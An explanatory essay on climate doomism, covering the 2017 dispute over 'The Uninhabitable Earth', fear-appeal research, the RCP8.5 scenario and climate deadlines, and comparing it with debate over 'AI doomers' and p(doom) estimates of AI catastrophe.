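# The dispute over climate doomism and what it teaches about warnings of AI catastrophe

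## What do "doomism" and "doomer" mean?

Climate doomism is the belief, or the message, that it is too late to prevent a climate catastrophe and that effort is therefore pointless. Since 2017 climate scientists, journalists and activists have argued over whether describing global warming as an apocalypse moves people to act or persuades them to give up. There is a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI), which some researchers and heads of AI companies warn could kill everyone. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they mostly fear that people will either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Critics call those who give such warnings "doomers", and many of the complaints about them sound like complaints about climate doomism. Whether the complaints are the same depends first on what the two words mean.

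According to Merriam-Webster's entry for "doomer", the oldest senses of "doom" in English concerned laws and judgments, and a "doomer" could be a judge who pronounced sentence. By the fifteenth century "doom" also meant destiny, usually an unhappy one, and it can also mean ruin or death. So a person who says "we are doomed" may mean that something terrible lies ahead, or that the outcome is already decided and can't be changed.

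### Four claims in one word

In both debates "doom" can stand for at least four claims: that the danger is very large, that catastrophe is likely, that catastrophe is certain, and that nothing can be done. An invented speaker on each subject might put them like this:

| Claim | About the climate | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is very large | "Three degrees of warming would ruin harvests and drown coastal cities." | "An AI system that escaped our control could kill everyone." |
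| Catastrophe is likely | "Governments will probably let it get that hot." | "If companies carry on like this, that will probably happen." |
| Catastrophe is certain | "Three degrees is coming, and only the date is in doubt." | "Someone will build that system, and it will kill us." |
| Nothing can be done | "Cutting emissions now would change nothing." | "No law, treaty or research would make any difference." |

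A person can accept the upper two rows and reject the lower two. A campaigner may believe that three degrees of warming would be ruinous and that governments will probably allow it, and still spend her weekends trying to close a coal plant because she thinks closing it helps. A computer scientist may lobby for a treaty because he thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone. Both are gloomy, but neither is a fatalist, someone who believes the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does.

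Likelihood and hopelessness are easy to confuse because a single probability doesn't show whether someone thinks action would help. People who worry about AI often share their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks the chance is 80% if governments carry on as they are and 20% if they act together, and sees a 25% chance that they will act together. Her p(doom) is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. Her neighbour thinks the chance is 65% whatever governments do. Both report the same p(doom), but only she thinks joint action would reduce the danger.

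Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic people in the AI debate, dislikes p(doom) partly on these grounds. The post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the chance of catastrophe given a particular course of action, and that people who give the same number may have very different pictures of the world. He would rather ask people for the smallest policy that they think would prevent extinction. Some commenters found that question no clearer, since a real policy lowers the chance of extinction but seldom eliminates it. Even so, anyone who can name a policy in answer thinks extinction could be prevented, and so is not a fatalist.

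Believing that catastrophe is certain is also different from believing that nothing can be done about it. Jem Bendell's 2018 paper *Deep Adaptation* asked readers to consider what follows if it is too late to avert a global environmental catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now alive. Bendell (2026), in *The Alarmists Were Right and That Matters Now More Than Ever*, stands by that premise and treats catastrophe as more or less settled, but he also complains that policy neglects the regeneration of nature, which he thinks could slow the destabilisation of the climate. Conversely, if an asteroid had even odds of hitting the Earth and no rocket could reach it in time, catastrophe would be far from certain, but nothing could be done about it.

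Climate doomism is further complicated by the fact that warming comes in degrees. Killjoy (2026) reports in *Beyond Climate Optimism, Beyond Climate Pessimism* that the United Nations conceded in early September 2026 that the world cannot keep warming within 1.5°C, the limit governments had hoped to hold. Although that target is certain to be missed, how much hotter the world will get is still open, and Killjoy, who thinks the outlook is dire, still argues for shutting down fossil-fuel infrastructure. Diana Stuart argues more generally in *Rejecting Climate Doomism* that every fraction of a degree avoided saves lives. Human extinction doesn't come in degrees, so someone who fears it from AI can offer a listener the prospect of making it less likely, but not less severe.

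### Who gets called a doomer

In climate debate, "doomer" usually means a person who believes that nothing can be done. Liz Georges, in *What you need to know about climate "doomers"*, written for the conservation organisation WWF, uses it for people who accept that the climate is changing but see action as pointless because they believe nobody can stop it. The climate scientist Michael Mann, the best-known critic of doomism, and the tropical-medicine specialist Peter Hotez use the word for people who say it is too late to act, and quote one, Eliot Jacobson, who calls himself a doomer. But Mann and Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, also write of "soft doomism", the view that cutting emissions will not be enough to prevent catastrophic warming. They apply this term to the climate scientist James Hansen, who wants to consider cooling the planet artificially. Whether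 or not that is a good idea, Hansen is proposing a remedy, so he does not believe that nothing can be done.

Merriam-Webster quotes Genevieve Guenther, who writes about the language of climate politics, on the causes of doomerism. She says some people misread the science and think collapse is inevitable within a few decades. Others take pride in being the only ones who can face the truth. Still others despair because they believe the powerful are content to let the world burn, and Guenther finds this political frustration the most reasonable. Physicists can correct a misreading of the science, but they have no special authority on whether governments will act.

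In AI debate, "doomer" usually means someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to prevent it. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people who think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to avoid it, people who think it is highly probable but worth fighting, and people who think it is inevitable and not worth fighting. It says the last view is familiar from climate debate but uncommon in AI. The site belongs to people who worry about AI, so they have a motive to say this, but outside reporting mostly supports the claim. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for *MIT Technology Review*, draws on conversations with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. They generally favoured stronger regulation, which suggests they thought something could still help. The article adds that many people in this group would rather call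 themselves AI safety advocates than doomsayers.

Some evidence points the other way. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) found AI doomers "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism", and quoted Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, as saying that "we've run out of time" to put sufficient technical safeguards in place. According to the article, all that remains is to raise the alarm. This is despair about one kind of remedy, since people who raise an alarm normally hope that someone will respond, and a government that stopped AI development would not need the missing safeguards. Still, a reader who saw only the words "we've run out of time" could easily mistake them for the climate doomer's message.

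The label "AI doomer" is also applied to people who put the chance of catastrophe well below "likely". Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, puts the danger at 10% to 20% and calls any such figure a wild guess. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. These figures do not all measure the same outcome, since some speakers mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Rob Bensinger has proposed separate names, none of which has caught on, for different levels of worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do whatever people can. On his scale, which AISafety.info sets out, Hinton would count as "AGI-wary" (about 2% to 20%) and Yampolskiy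 as "AGI-grim" (above 80%).

People still use "doomer" partly because it is short and partly because it is useful to opponents of the people it describes. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes how its writer had assumed the word meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and found that they understood it differently. The post also observes that people who fit the description seldom call themselves doomers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Merriam-Webster covers both debates with one definition, in which a doomer is extremely pessimistic about, for instance, AI or the climate, "often to the point that they believe nothing can be done". Readers who know the word from the climate debate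 will tend to assume that AI doomers also think nothing can be done.

Any comparison between the two debates has to allow for this difference. Critics can fairly say that a climate doomer is telling people to give up, though he may reply that giving up is rational. The same criticism is false when aimed at someone who expects AI to kill everyone and is asking for a treaty. A critic may instead accuse that person of alarmism, which means overstating a danger, whether or not the warning says that people can avert it. Or the critic may be predicting that listeners will hear "likely" as "hopeless" and become less willing to act, vote, give or organise, an effect known in this debate as demobilisation. That prediction could be right even if the speaker never said anything hopeless, and judging it requires some psychology.

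### Fear appeals and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Health campaigns have relied on fear appeals for decades, with uneven results. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some of them fail. Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* describes the model as the most frequently used theory of its kind.

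In the model, a listener makes two judgements in turn. The first is how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely, the message has no effect. If it seems serious, the listener then judges efficacy, which combines self-efficacy, the belief that one can take the recommended action, and response efficacy, the belief that the action would work. People who see both threat and efficacy as high try to control the danger. Those who see the threat as high but efficacy as low control their fear instead, by refusing to think about the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the message is manipulative. In an example from Witte (1995), *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a woman who trusts sunscreen and can use it will pack some for the beach, while one who thinks "it's too late for me" will try not to think about skin cancer.

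In this theory, fear is neither good nor bad on its own. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health authorities urged about 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and the remedy fairly simple, but hardly anyone tested because people did not feel threatened. As a threat grows, people with moderate faith in the remedy become more willing to act, until they reach what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat seems to outweigh anything they could do and they give up.

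Witte tried to locate that point by putting a person's answers about efficacy and threat on comparable scales, then subtracting the threat score from the efficacy score. A positive result should mean that the person is controlling the danger, and a negative one that the person is controlling fear. In her simplified example, someone who scores 22 on threat and 7 on efficacy gets −15. If the efficacy score rose to 23 and the threat score stayed the same, the result would be +1. In a pilot with 40 students who read a message about AIDS, those with positive results had better attitudes to condoms, but the difference in their intentions to use them was small enough to be due to chance. The formula is also limited because it measures each person against the sample average. It will therefore tend to put roughly half of any audience on each side of zero, and cannot show that a whole audience has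 lost heart.

The evidence for this theory is mixed, even in its original field of health. *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) describes how Witte and a colleague pooled 96 studies in 2000 to compare Witte's model with a simpler one, in which threat and efficacy each add to a message's effect independently. Both models fitted the data, but the simpler one fitted better. This matters for doomism because, if the simpler model is right, a frightening message that offers no remedy still moves people more than a mild message that offers none. In Witte's model, the frightening message does no better, because the fear leads to avoidance. The pooled studies did show that stronger fear appeals provoke more defensiveness, especially when the case for the remedy is weak. The least disputed finding is that telling people how to cope with a threat helps. *Fear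 appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that three separate reviews of the evidence support this.

Applying the model to politics rather than health takes some care. Sunscreen protects the person who wears it, but one voter cannot halt global warming or stop an AI company, so response efficacy in politics depends on what other people do. Ferrara and colleagues describe an extension of the model that adds collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed together. It was tried in interviews with 400 people in Namibia. The way the model classifies responses also needs reconsidering. When people who live beside a nuclear reactor join angry protests, Witte classifies their anger as fear control, alongside denial, whereas a climate or AI campaigner would count the same protest as action.

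### Truth, effect and label

A warning of catastrophe raises three separate questions: whether it is true, how it affects the people who hear it, and why its opponents and supporters use the word "doomer". Evidence on one question does little to answer the others. Whether people respond to a warning with despair or protest does not establish whether it is accurate. Neither the label "doomer" nor a forecaster's resentment of it establishes whether the forecast is right.

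## What did scientists dispute in "The Uninhabitable Earth"?

On 9 July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a cover story by the journalist David Wallace-Wells. Within days climate scientists were arguing about its accuracy and its likely effect on readers. In print it ran as *When Will The Planet Be Too Hot For Humans?* (2017) and promised to tell readers what scientists fear "when they're not being cautious". The libertarian magazine Reason (2017) quotes its central claim, that unless billions of people significantly change how they live, parts of the Earth will probably become close to uninhabitable as soon as the end of this century. Wallace-Wells also described deadly heat, failing harvests, choking smog, endless war and plagues escaping from melted ice.

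Wallace-Wells told readers that he was describing where the planet was heading without aggressive action, not predicting what would happen, because that depended on how people responded. He thought it unlikely that all of his scenarios would come true in full, but he called them the baseline. In his introduction to an annotated edition, Wallace-Wells (2017) reported that by 14 July the story was already the most-read in the magazine's history. He described his method there as applying current science to the median and high-end "business-as-usual" projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Much of the later argument was about whether a high-end projection can also be business as usual.

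### Mann's two complaints

Michael Mann, whom Wallace-Wells had interviewed but not quoted, replied on Facebook the day after publication. In the post, reproduced in Common Dreams' *Fear Won't Save Us* (2017), he objected to the story's "doomist framing" and said Wallace-Wells had overstated the science. He argued that such overstatement makes the problem look unsolvable and leaves people feeling hopeless.

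Two days later Mann made the same case in *The Washington Post* with Susan Joy Hassol, who runs a climate communication organisation, and the cartoonist Tom Toles. *Doomsday scenarios are as harmful as climate change denial* (Mann, Hassol and Toles, 2017) began with Guy McPherson, an ecologist who expected humanity to be extinct within ten years. They pointed out that if he is right, there is as little reason to cut emissions as if climate change were a hoax. They then presented Wallace-Wells's story as a subtler version of the same doomism.

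McPherson fits the definition of a doomist, but Wallace-Wells fits it badly. His central sentence begins with the condition "absent a significant adjustment", which makes sense only if adjusting would help. Mann left out both this condition and the words "parts of" when he wrote on Facebook that the story argued climate change "will render the Earth uninhabitable" by the end of the century. The newspaper version softened "will" to "could" but still referred to the whole Earth.

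Mann's reading was somewhat understandable, because the title suggested it and a few passages sounded fatalistic. Wallace-Wells wrote, for example, that most of the scientists he spoke to assumed Miami and Bangladesh would be lost within the century even if the world stopped burning fossil fuels within a decade.

### The factual objections

Scientists reviewed the story line by line on Climate Feedback, a website where researchers annotate press coverage of the climate. Their overall score was −0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, which the site classes as low credibility. They judged only the story's accuracy, not whether it was wise to write about worst cases. By 13 July, Climate Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017) had 16 reviewers, most of whom had tagged the story as alarmist, imprecise and misleading. Other sources give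 different numbers of reviewers. Early reports, including The Independent's *Climate change doomsday warning of ‘rolling death smog’ and 'perpetual war'* (2017), counted 14, while Sierra Club's *Fear Factor* (2017), an environmental organisation's defence of the story, gives 17. The final version of the review, which Science Feedback now hosts, names 16 reviewers and adds Mann as a guest commentator, so he is probably the seventeenth.

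The plainest mistake concerned satellite data. Wallace-Wells wrote that new data showed the planet had warmed more than twice as fast since 1998 as scientists had thought. Mann said this was simply untrue. Carl Mears, whose group at Remote Sensing Systems produced the data, said it was true of his group's record but misleading. The group's correction had made the warming trend from 1998 to 2016 about 2.6 times as large as before. But 1998 was unusually hot, so any trend that starts there looks small, and even a modest correction can more than double it. For a trend starting in 1999, the corrected figure is 1.6 times the old one. Weather balloons had shown faster warming for years, so the correction brought one lagging record closer to the others. It gave scientists no reason to think the planet was warming twice as fast as they had believed. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn thought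 the correction was good news, if anything, because it reduced the uncertainty.

Scientists also disputed the article's claims about methane from permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. Wallace-Wells wrote that all of the carbon stored in permafrost, a huge amount, was "scheduled to be released", partly as methane, which he said had 86 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. Charles Koven of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied that most of the old carbon would probably emerge as carbon dioxide. He also objected that the 86 compares equal weights of the two gases, when the comparison should be per atom of carbon. Carbon dioxide weighs 2.75 times as much as methane for each atom of carbon, so the proper multiple is 86 divided by 2.75, or about 31. David Archer of the University of Chicago added that the comparison leaves out how long each gas lasts, since most of the methane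 that escapes now will have turned into carbon dioxide by the time warming peaks.

Vasilii Petrenko, who studies ancient air trapped in ice, had found that old carbon contributed little to a rapid rise in methane during a warm spell 11,600 years ago. He thought the probability of a large future release was low but not zero, and Koven also would not rule out more serious effects from thawing permafrost. So "scheduled" was an error, but Wallace-Wells could legitimately have presented a large methane release as an unlikely disaster.

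The objections about uninhabitability mainly concerned emphasis. Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, said it was "pure hyperbole" to suggest that the Earth could become uninhabitable on anything like the story's timescale. Daniel Swain of the University of California said that no plausible scenario makes the whole planet uninhabitable. Those are good objections to the title, but the sentence about "parts of the Earth" held up better. Sweating can't cool people when the air is hot and humid enough. Alexis Berg of Harvard pointed to studies projecting that conditions around the Persian Gulf would pass that limit for part of the year by 2100. Berg knew of no similar result for other regions, and concluded that the phrase was technically correct but might imply more than researchers had established.

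Wallace-Wells also wrote that Karachi and Kolkata would become close to uninhabitable even at two degrees of warming, because deadly heatwaves would strike them every year. Kristie Ebi of the University of Washington answered that such projections leave out how people adapt to heat. People acclimatise, buy air conditioners and open cooling centres. Heatwaves of a given temperature have become less deadly over recent decades. Berg still thought Wallace-Wells was right to highlight extreme heat, which the public tends to underrate.

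Wallace-Wells took a rule that grain yields fall by 10% for each degree of warming and multiplied it by five degrees to get half as much grain by the end of the century. David Battisti, whose research with Rosamond Naylor the story praised, explained that the 10% came from controlled field sites and described the effect of local temperature with everything else held constant. Berg, who had seen no study that predicted a global fall of 50%, added that the calculation treats every crop as if it were already growing at its ideal temperature. But Battisti largely agreed that the tropics are already too warm for the major grains and that further warming will cut yields in the main producing regions.

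The reviewers dealt with many smaller claims in the same way, and some of those claims stood up.

| Claim in the story | Reviewers' reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures can shift by ten degrees or more in a decade | Berg knew of such swings in Greenland, but not across the globe | Error, later changed to five degrees in thirteen years |
| IPCC reports don't fully account for clouds or for lost ice, which reflects sunlight | Koven and Berg said that climate models include both | Error |
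| Forecasts of unprecedented drought nearly everywhere food grows are "basically unanimous" | Betts and Battisti said that rainfall forecasts are very uncertain, and Betts expected some regions to get wetter | Overstated certainty |
| Bangladesh has little chance of surviving the century | Betts said that flooding is a serious threat but that much of the country is not at risk of permanent inundation | Exaggeration |
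| Seas will rise at least four feet, and possibly ten, by 2100 | Benjamin Horton said that published research supports this | No error, though ten feet is an extreme case |

### The case for describing the worst

Even with every sentence in that table corrected, Wallace-Wells's story would have been frightening and almost entirely about bad outcomes. The reviewers disagreed about whether that would have been a fault. Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter thought the story did no good at all. Archer thought it had errors, but that its overall thrust was not wrong or out of bounds. Venema welcomed the attention to unlikely outcomes because they can make up a large part of the total risk. Suppose a town has a 95% chance of a flood that costs £1 million and a 5% chance of one that costs £100 million. The expected cost is £5.95 million, of which £5 million comes from the unlikely flood.

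Swain added that warming is more likely to exceed the central estimate than to fall below it. He and Berg therefore accepted describing bad cases, but complained that Wallace-Wells moved from two degrees to four to six without telling readers how likely each was. I think this is the best of the factual criticisms, because readers can easily mistake a worst case with no probability attached for a forecast.

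Wallace-Wells answered with the annotated edition, which listed his sources and made four corrections and adjustments that he called minor. He revised the sentence about satellites to concede that the underlying story was "considerably less alarming than the headlines". He stood by the rest and argued that the public underestimates the danger partly because writers have spent too little time on the worse half of the possible outcomes. He also accepted the word "alarmist", though he took it to mean someone who is alarmed, while his critics meant someone who exaggerates. Other journalists took his side. The blog Fabius Maximus (2017) disagreed with two of them: David Roberts at Vox, who defended reporting on worst cases, and Susan Matthews at Slate, whose article included the line that the story was "not scary enough".

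Scientists later made a more careful version of the argument. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied warming of 3°C or more too little, given how likely it was, and that prudent risk management has to cover unlikely catastrophes. They proposed a research programme on whether climate change could cause mass deaths or bring down societies, for instance if failed harvests led to conflict. This partly answers Berg's complaint, because the programme would study how such disasters might happen rather than only describe them.

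Wallace-Wells expanded his story into a book in 2019. Its opening line, "It is worse, much worse, than you think" (Barajas, 2019, *Read a chapter from 'The Uninhabitable Earth'*), is gloomier than the original's. By then, according to Guernica (2019), some of the experts who had criticised the story were appearing on television with him to support him. *In 'The Uninhabitable Earth,' Apocalypse Is Now*, a review reprinted by Pulse Uganda, quotes his view of writing about the climate that "Any story that sticks is a good one", a standard for persuasion that a false story can also meet.

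### RCP8.5

Climate modellers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit before they can forecast warming. RCP8.5, published in 2011, was the highest of the standard assumptions behind the IPCC's 2013–14 reports. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, trapped at the Earth's surface and in its atmosphere by 2100. In this scenario, countries make no effort to cut emissions and burn ever more fossil fuel, and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air almost triples by 2100 (King, 2026, *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*). A successor, SSP5-8.5, kept emissions similarly high.

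Researchers and journalists often called this future "business as usual", and Wallace-Wells's reviewers mostly did not object. Christopher Colose, a climate scientist at NASA who dismissed several of the story's scenarios as ridiculous, agreed that warming could reach four or five degrees by 2100 if people did nothing about emissions. Yet the choice of scenario mattered more than most of the errors the reviewers caught. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old scenarios through a current climate model and got 4.9°C of warming by 2100 for RCP8.5. The five degrees of warming at which Wallace-Wells predicted half as much grain was therefore close to the middle of the range for that scenario, but the scenario's assumption about emissions was doubtful.

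Doubts about RCP8.5 were in print by 2017 and grew over the following years. In April 2026 the team that designs scenarios for the next IPCC assessment dropped emissions that high. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such emissions "have become implausible" because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have risen more slowly than the scenario assumed. The new high scenario, in which governments abandon existing policies, has about half the total carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 from 2024 to 2100. Hausfather calculates that it leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.6°C to 4.4°C, so five degrees by then is now outside the range.

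People disagree about whether to celebrate the revisions as progress or count them as an admission of error. King, who helped to design the new scenarios, credits climate action. Roger Pielke Jr., who has criticised RCP8.5 for years, calls the revisions a retreat in *The Retreat Continues* (2026). Hausfather's estimate partly supports both views. Current policies point to about 2.9°C of warming, roughly 1.7°C below SSP5-8.5, and he attributes about 0.7°C of the gap to real progress. The remaining degree or so is there because the old scenario was never very likely.

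Wallace-Wells had changed his mind by October 2022, when he wrote in *Beyond Catastrophe*, an essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, that the world had cut expected warming almost in half in five years, to between two and three degrees. He credited cheap renewables, political mobilisation and a clearer picture of the future of energy. If Hausfather's estimate is right, the clearer picture accounts for more than half of that reduction, and the outlook in 2017 was less bleak than Wallace-Wells had told his readers.

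Extreme warming is still possible. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment", attach no probabilities to their scenarios and accept that the future may fall outside them. WCRP, which coordinates the modelling, warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* (2026) that warming could still pass 4°C by 2100, because the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the central estimate. Even under current policies, Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. Bad outcomes are therefore still worth studying without RCP8.5, but presenting that scenario as the expected future is no longer justified.

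Politicians have used the revision for their own purposes. In May 2025 a White House executive order cited official uses of RCP8.5 as examples of misleading science. A year later President Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, and accused his opponents of "Climate Alarmism". McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the IPCC does not develop the scenarios and has not called any of them wrong. In August 2026 the administration proposed removing most references to the highest scenarios from the official US climate assessment. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, calls this a serious mistake.

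In 2017, Friedlingstein warned that the magazine story would be easy to disprove, and that people would then conclude that the whole problem was exaggerated. Trump's post follows that pattern, though it concerns a scenario rather than the story. But Trump had been calling climate change a hoax well before Wallace-Wells wrote about it, so more careful journalism would probably not have changed his mind.

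### Evidence that readers would give up

Mann's other complaint, that the story would paralyse people, does not depend on any of these corrections. In the *Post*, Mann and colleagues wrote that research shows that worry, interest and hope motivate people most, and that fear "does not motivate" and often drives people away from the subject. They named no study and gave no evidence about people who had read the story. The Verge's *Why scare tactics won't stop climate change* (2017) made a similar argument.

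The sociologist Kari Norgaard, quoted in CRC Research's *The problem with climate doomsday reporting and how to move beyond it*, put the objection more modestly, saying that people need a way to interpret the facts and to "know there's something they can do". This is close to what Witte called efficacy, and it has decent support from health research. It is a reason to tell readers about remedies, but not to leave out the threat. The flat claim that fear does not motivate people went further than the health research, in which frightening messages often worked. Experiments with climate messages have since tested that claim more directly.

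Wallace-Wells replied that complacency was a far bigger problem than fatalism and that many more people were not scared enough than were too scared, but he had no better evidence than his critics and cited no survey. Neither side reported asking readers what they did after finishing the story. Its record audience shows that a bleak headline can attract people, but not whether they then joined a campaign, changed their vote or tried to think about something else.

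## How did climate deadlines feed the belief that it is too late?

In October 2018, fifteen months after Wallace-Wells's story, the IPCC published a special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Governments had asked for it when they adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015. Within months campaigners in many countries were repeating that, according to the IPCC, humanity had twelve years left. A deadline like that gives people a reason to hurry, but also to stop trying once the date has passed.

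### What the IPCC wrote about 2030

The year 2030 appears in two of the main findings of *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018). The report estimated that people had already warmed the planet by about 1°C and that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. It also examined modelled futures in which warming stays within 1.5°C or overshoots it only slightly. In those futures, carbon dioxide emissions fall about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add, around 2050. For a limit of 2°C, emissions fall about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

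The IPCC gave a range of dates for reaching 1.5°C of warming and a pace of emissions cuts that would probably avoid exceeding it. It did not forecast a catastrophe in 2030. But on 8 October *The Guardian* ran a headline giving the world twelve years to limit a climate catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the number to the IPCC's range, which was 12 to 34 years away in 2018. The slogan kept only the earliest date. Wagner and Samaras write in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* that supporters of the Green New Deal in America and young people striking from school took up the slogan. They call the deadline both "entirely wrong" and "oh so right".

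Slogan writers seldom made clear whether chaos would begin after twelve years or whether people had twelve years to prevent it. Myles Allen of Oxford University, a lead author of the IPCC report, thought both versions misleading. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), he put the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C at around 2040. Warming could reach 1.5°C by 2030 if the planet had already warmed by 1.2°C and was warming by a quarter of a degree per decade, but he doubted that another quarter of a degree would feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike. The idea that people had twelve years to act implied there was time to spare, when emissions had to start falling at once. Allen also wrote that the battle would not be lost if the world failed to halve emissions by 2030.

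Some campaigners were more careful. CAN Europe (2021), a network of climate groups, summarised the report as finding that cuts by 2030 were "decisive to achieve 1.5°C", which is close to what the IPCC wrote. Leaving out "to achieve 1.5°C" makes the cuts sound like a condition for survival rather than for meeting a target.

The blog Tax Research UK objected that Allen had ignored tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in the climate feeds itself. The objection is reasonable, since Allen and his IPCC colleagues had written that warming of around 1.5°C to 2°C could destabilise the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which would raise the seas by several metres over hundreds or thousands of years. But nobody knows exactly where such thresholds lie, which is a reason to stop warming as early as possible, not to treat 2030 as more special than 2029 or 2035.

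### Greta Thunberg's five years

Greta Thunberg shared a shorter deadline on 21 June 2018, a few months before the IPCC's report came out. Aged 15 and two months away from her first school strike, she posted that a "top climate scientist" was warning that global warming "will wipe out all of humanity unless we stop using fossil fuels" within five years. She was quoting the first paragraph of an article that she linked to, according to Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn’t predict the world would end in June 2023*.

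The article came from Grit Post, an American website that has since closed, and concerned a talk about Arctic ice that James Anderson, an atmospheric chemist at Harvard, had given that January. *Greta Thunberg targeted with misleading headlines about deleted tweet* (Lloyd Parry, 2023) reports that Anderson put the chance of any permanent Arctic ice surviving after 2022 at "essentially zero" and wanted industry transformed within five years. When FactCheck.org asked him about human extinction, he called the line that Thunberg had shared a "complete fabrication" (*Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change*, 2023).

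Thunberg later deleted the post. In March 2023 a conservative website, The Post Millennial, reported that she had deleted it because the world had not ended. On 21 June Donald Trump Jr. told his Instagram followers that her prediction of the "beginning of the end of the world" was due that day, and more than 99,000 people liked his post.

Thunberg had not predicted that humanity would die out within five years. If a doctor tells a smoker that he will die of lung disease unless he quits within five years, the smoker doesn't prove the doctor wrong by being alive and still smoking in the sixth. Thunberg's sentence likewise set a deadline for action but no date for extinction. She had still spread a claim that the scientist, Anderson, never made, and his actual forecast failed. In June 2023 he explained that the last 15% to 20% of the floating ice had survived because Greenland's glaciers protected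 it. Grit Post had changed his five years to save the ice into five years to save humanity, and Thunberg's opponents then treated that as a prediction that humanity had only five years left.

### The argument over deadlines

Asayama and colleagues had warned of this kind of mockery in 2019. They expected people to lose faith in climate science when a disaster did not happen by the deadline. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) describes a similar warning in *Scientific American*, which also carried the complaint that the twelve-year deadline frightened people into feeling powerless.

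The deadline came from an attempt to measure danger. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators later expressed the danger as a temperature, and scientists converted the temperature into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before reaching it. Dividing the budget by annual emissions gives a deadline. The IPCC's 2018 budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C was 580 billion tonnes, which would last just under 14 years at the current rate of 42 billion tonnes a year. A different way of measuring global temperature raised the budget to 770 billion tonnes, or about 18 years. Several institutions put clocks on their websites that counted down to the second, even though uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions added or subtracted up to 400 billion tonnes, more than nine years' worth.

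Asayama and colleagues also thought that deadlines tempt politicians to cheat. A government could redefine the target to allow temporary overshoot, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight without cutting emissions. Leaders might use a declared emergency to justify authoritarian rule. Even well-meaning ones might judge a policy only by whether it met the target and overlook whether it was fair. They wanted the IPCC to contradict the slogan in public.

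These are mostly predictions, and the paper tests none of them. It does offer some evidence against them from campaigning, accepting that talk of a deadline may have added to a sense of urgency and citing the new youth movement as a sign of it.

Defenders of deadlines saw them as ordinary planning. Sou (2019), in *Don't kill climate deadlines*, argued that a deadline is just a target with a date and that nobody can organise a change on this scale without one. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a newsletter by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, adds that numerical targets gave campaigners something to hold governments to. Voters can check in 2031 whether a minister kept a promise to halve emissions by 2030, which they couldn't do if the minister had only promised to do their best.

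This defence works well for deadlines on promises, but less well for telling people that the world has a deadline. A broken promise calls for a new plan, but people who believe the world has run out of time may see no need for one. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years, and that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions failed to fall after 2020. When that deadline arrived, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked "Now what?" In 2022 the IPCC recalculated. Carbon Brief reports that in the new pathways to 1.5°C, emissions fell to 48% below their 2019 level by 2030. A cut of roughly the same size as before now had to happen in eight years instead of twelve.

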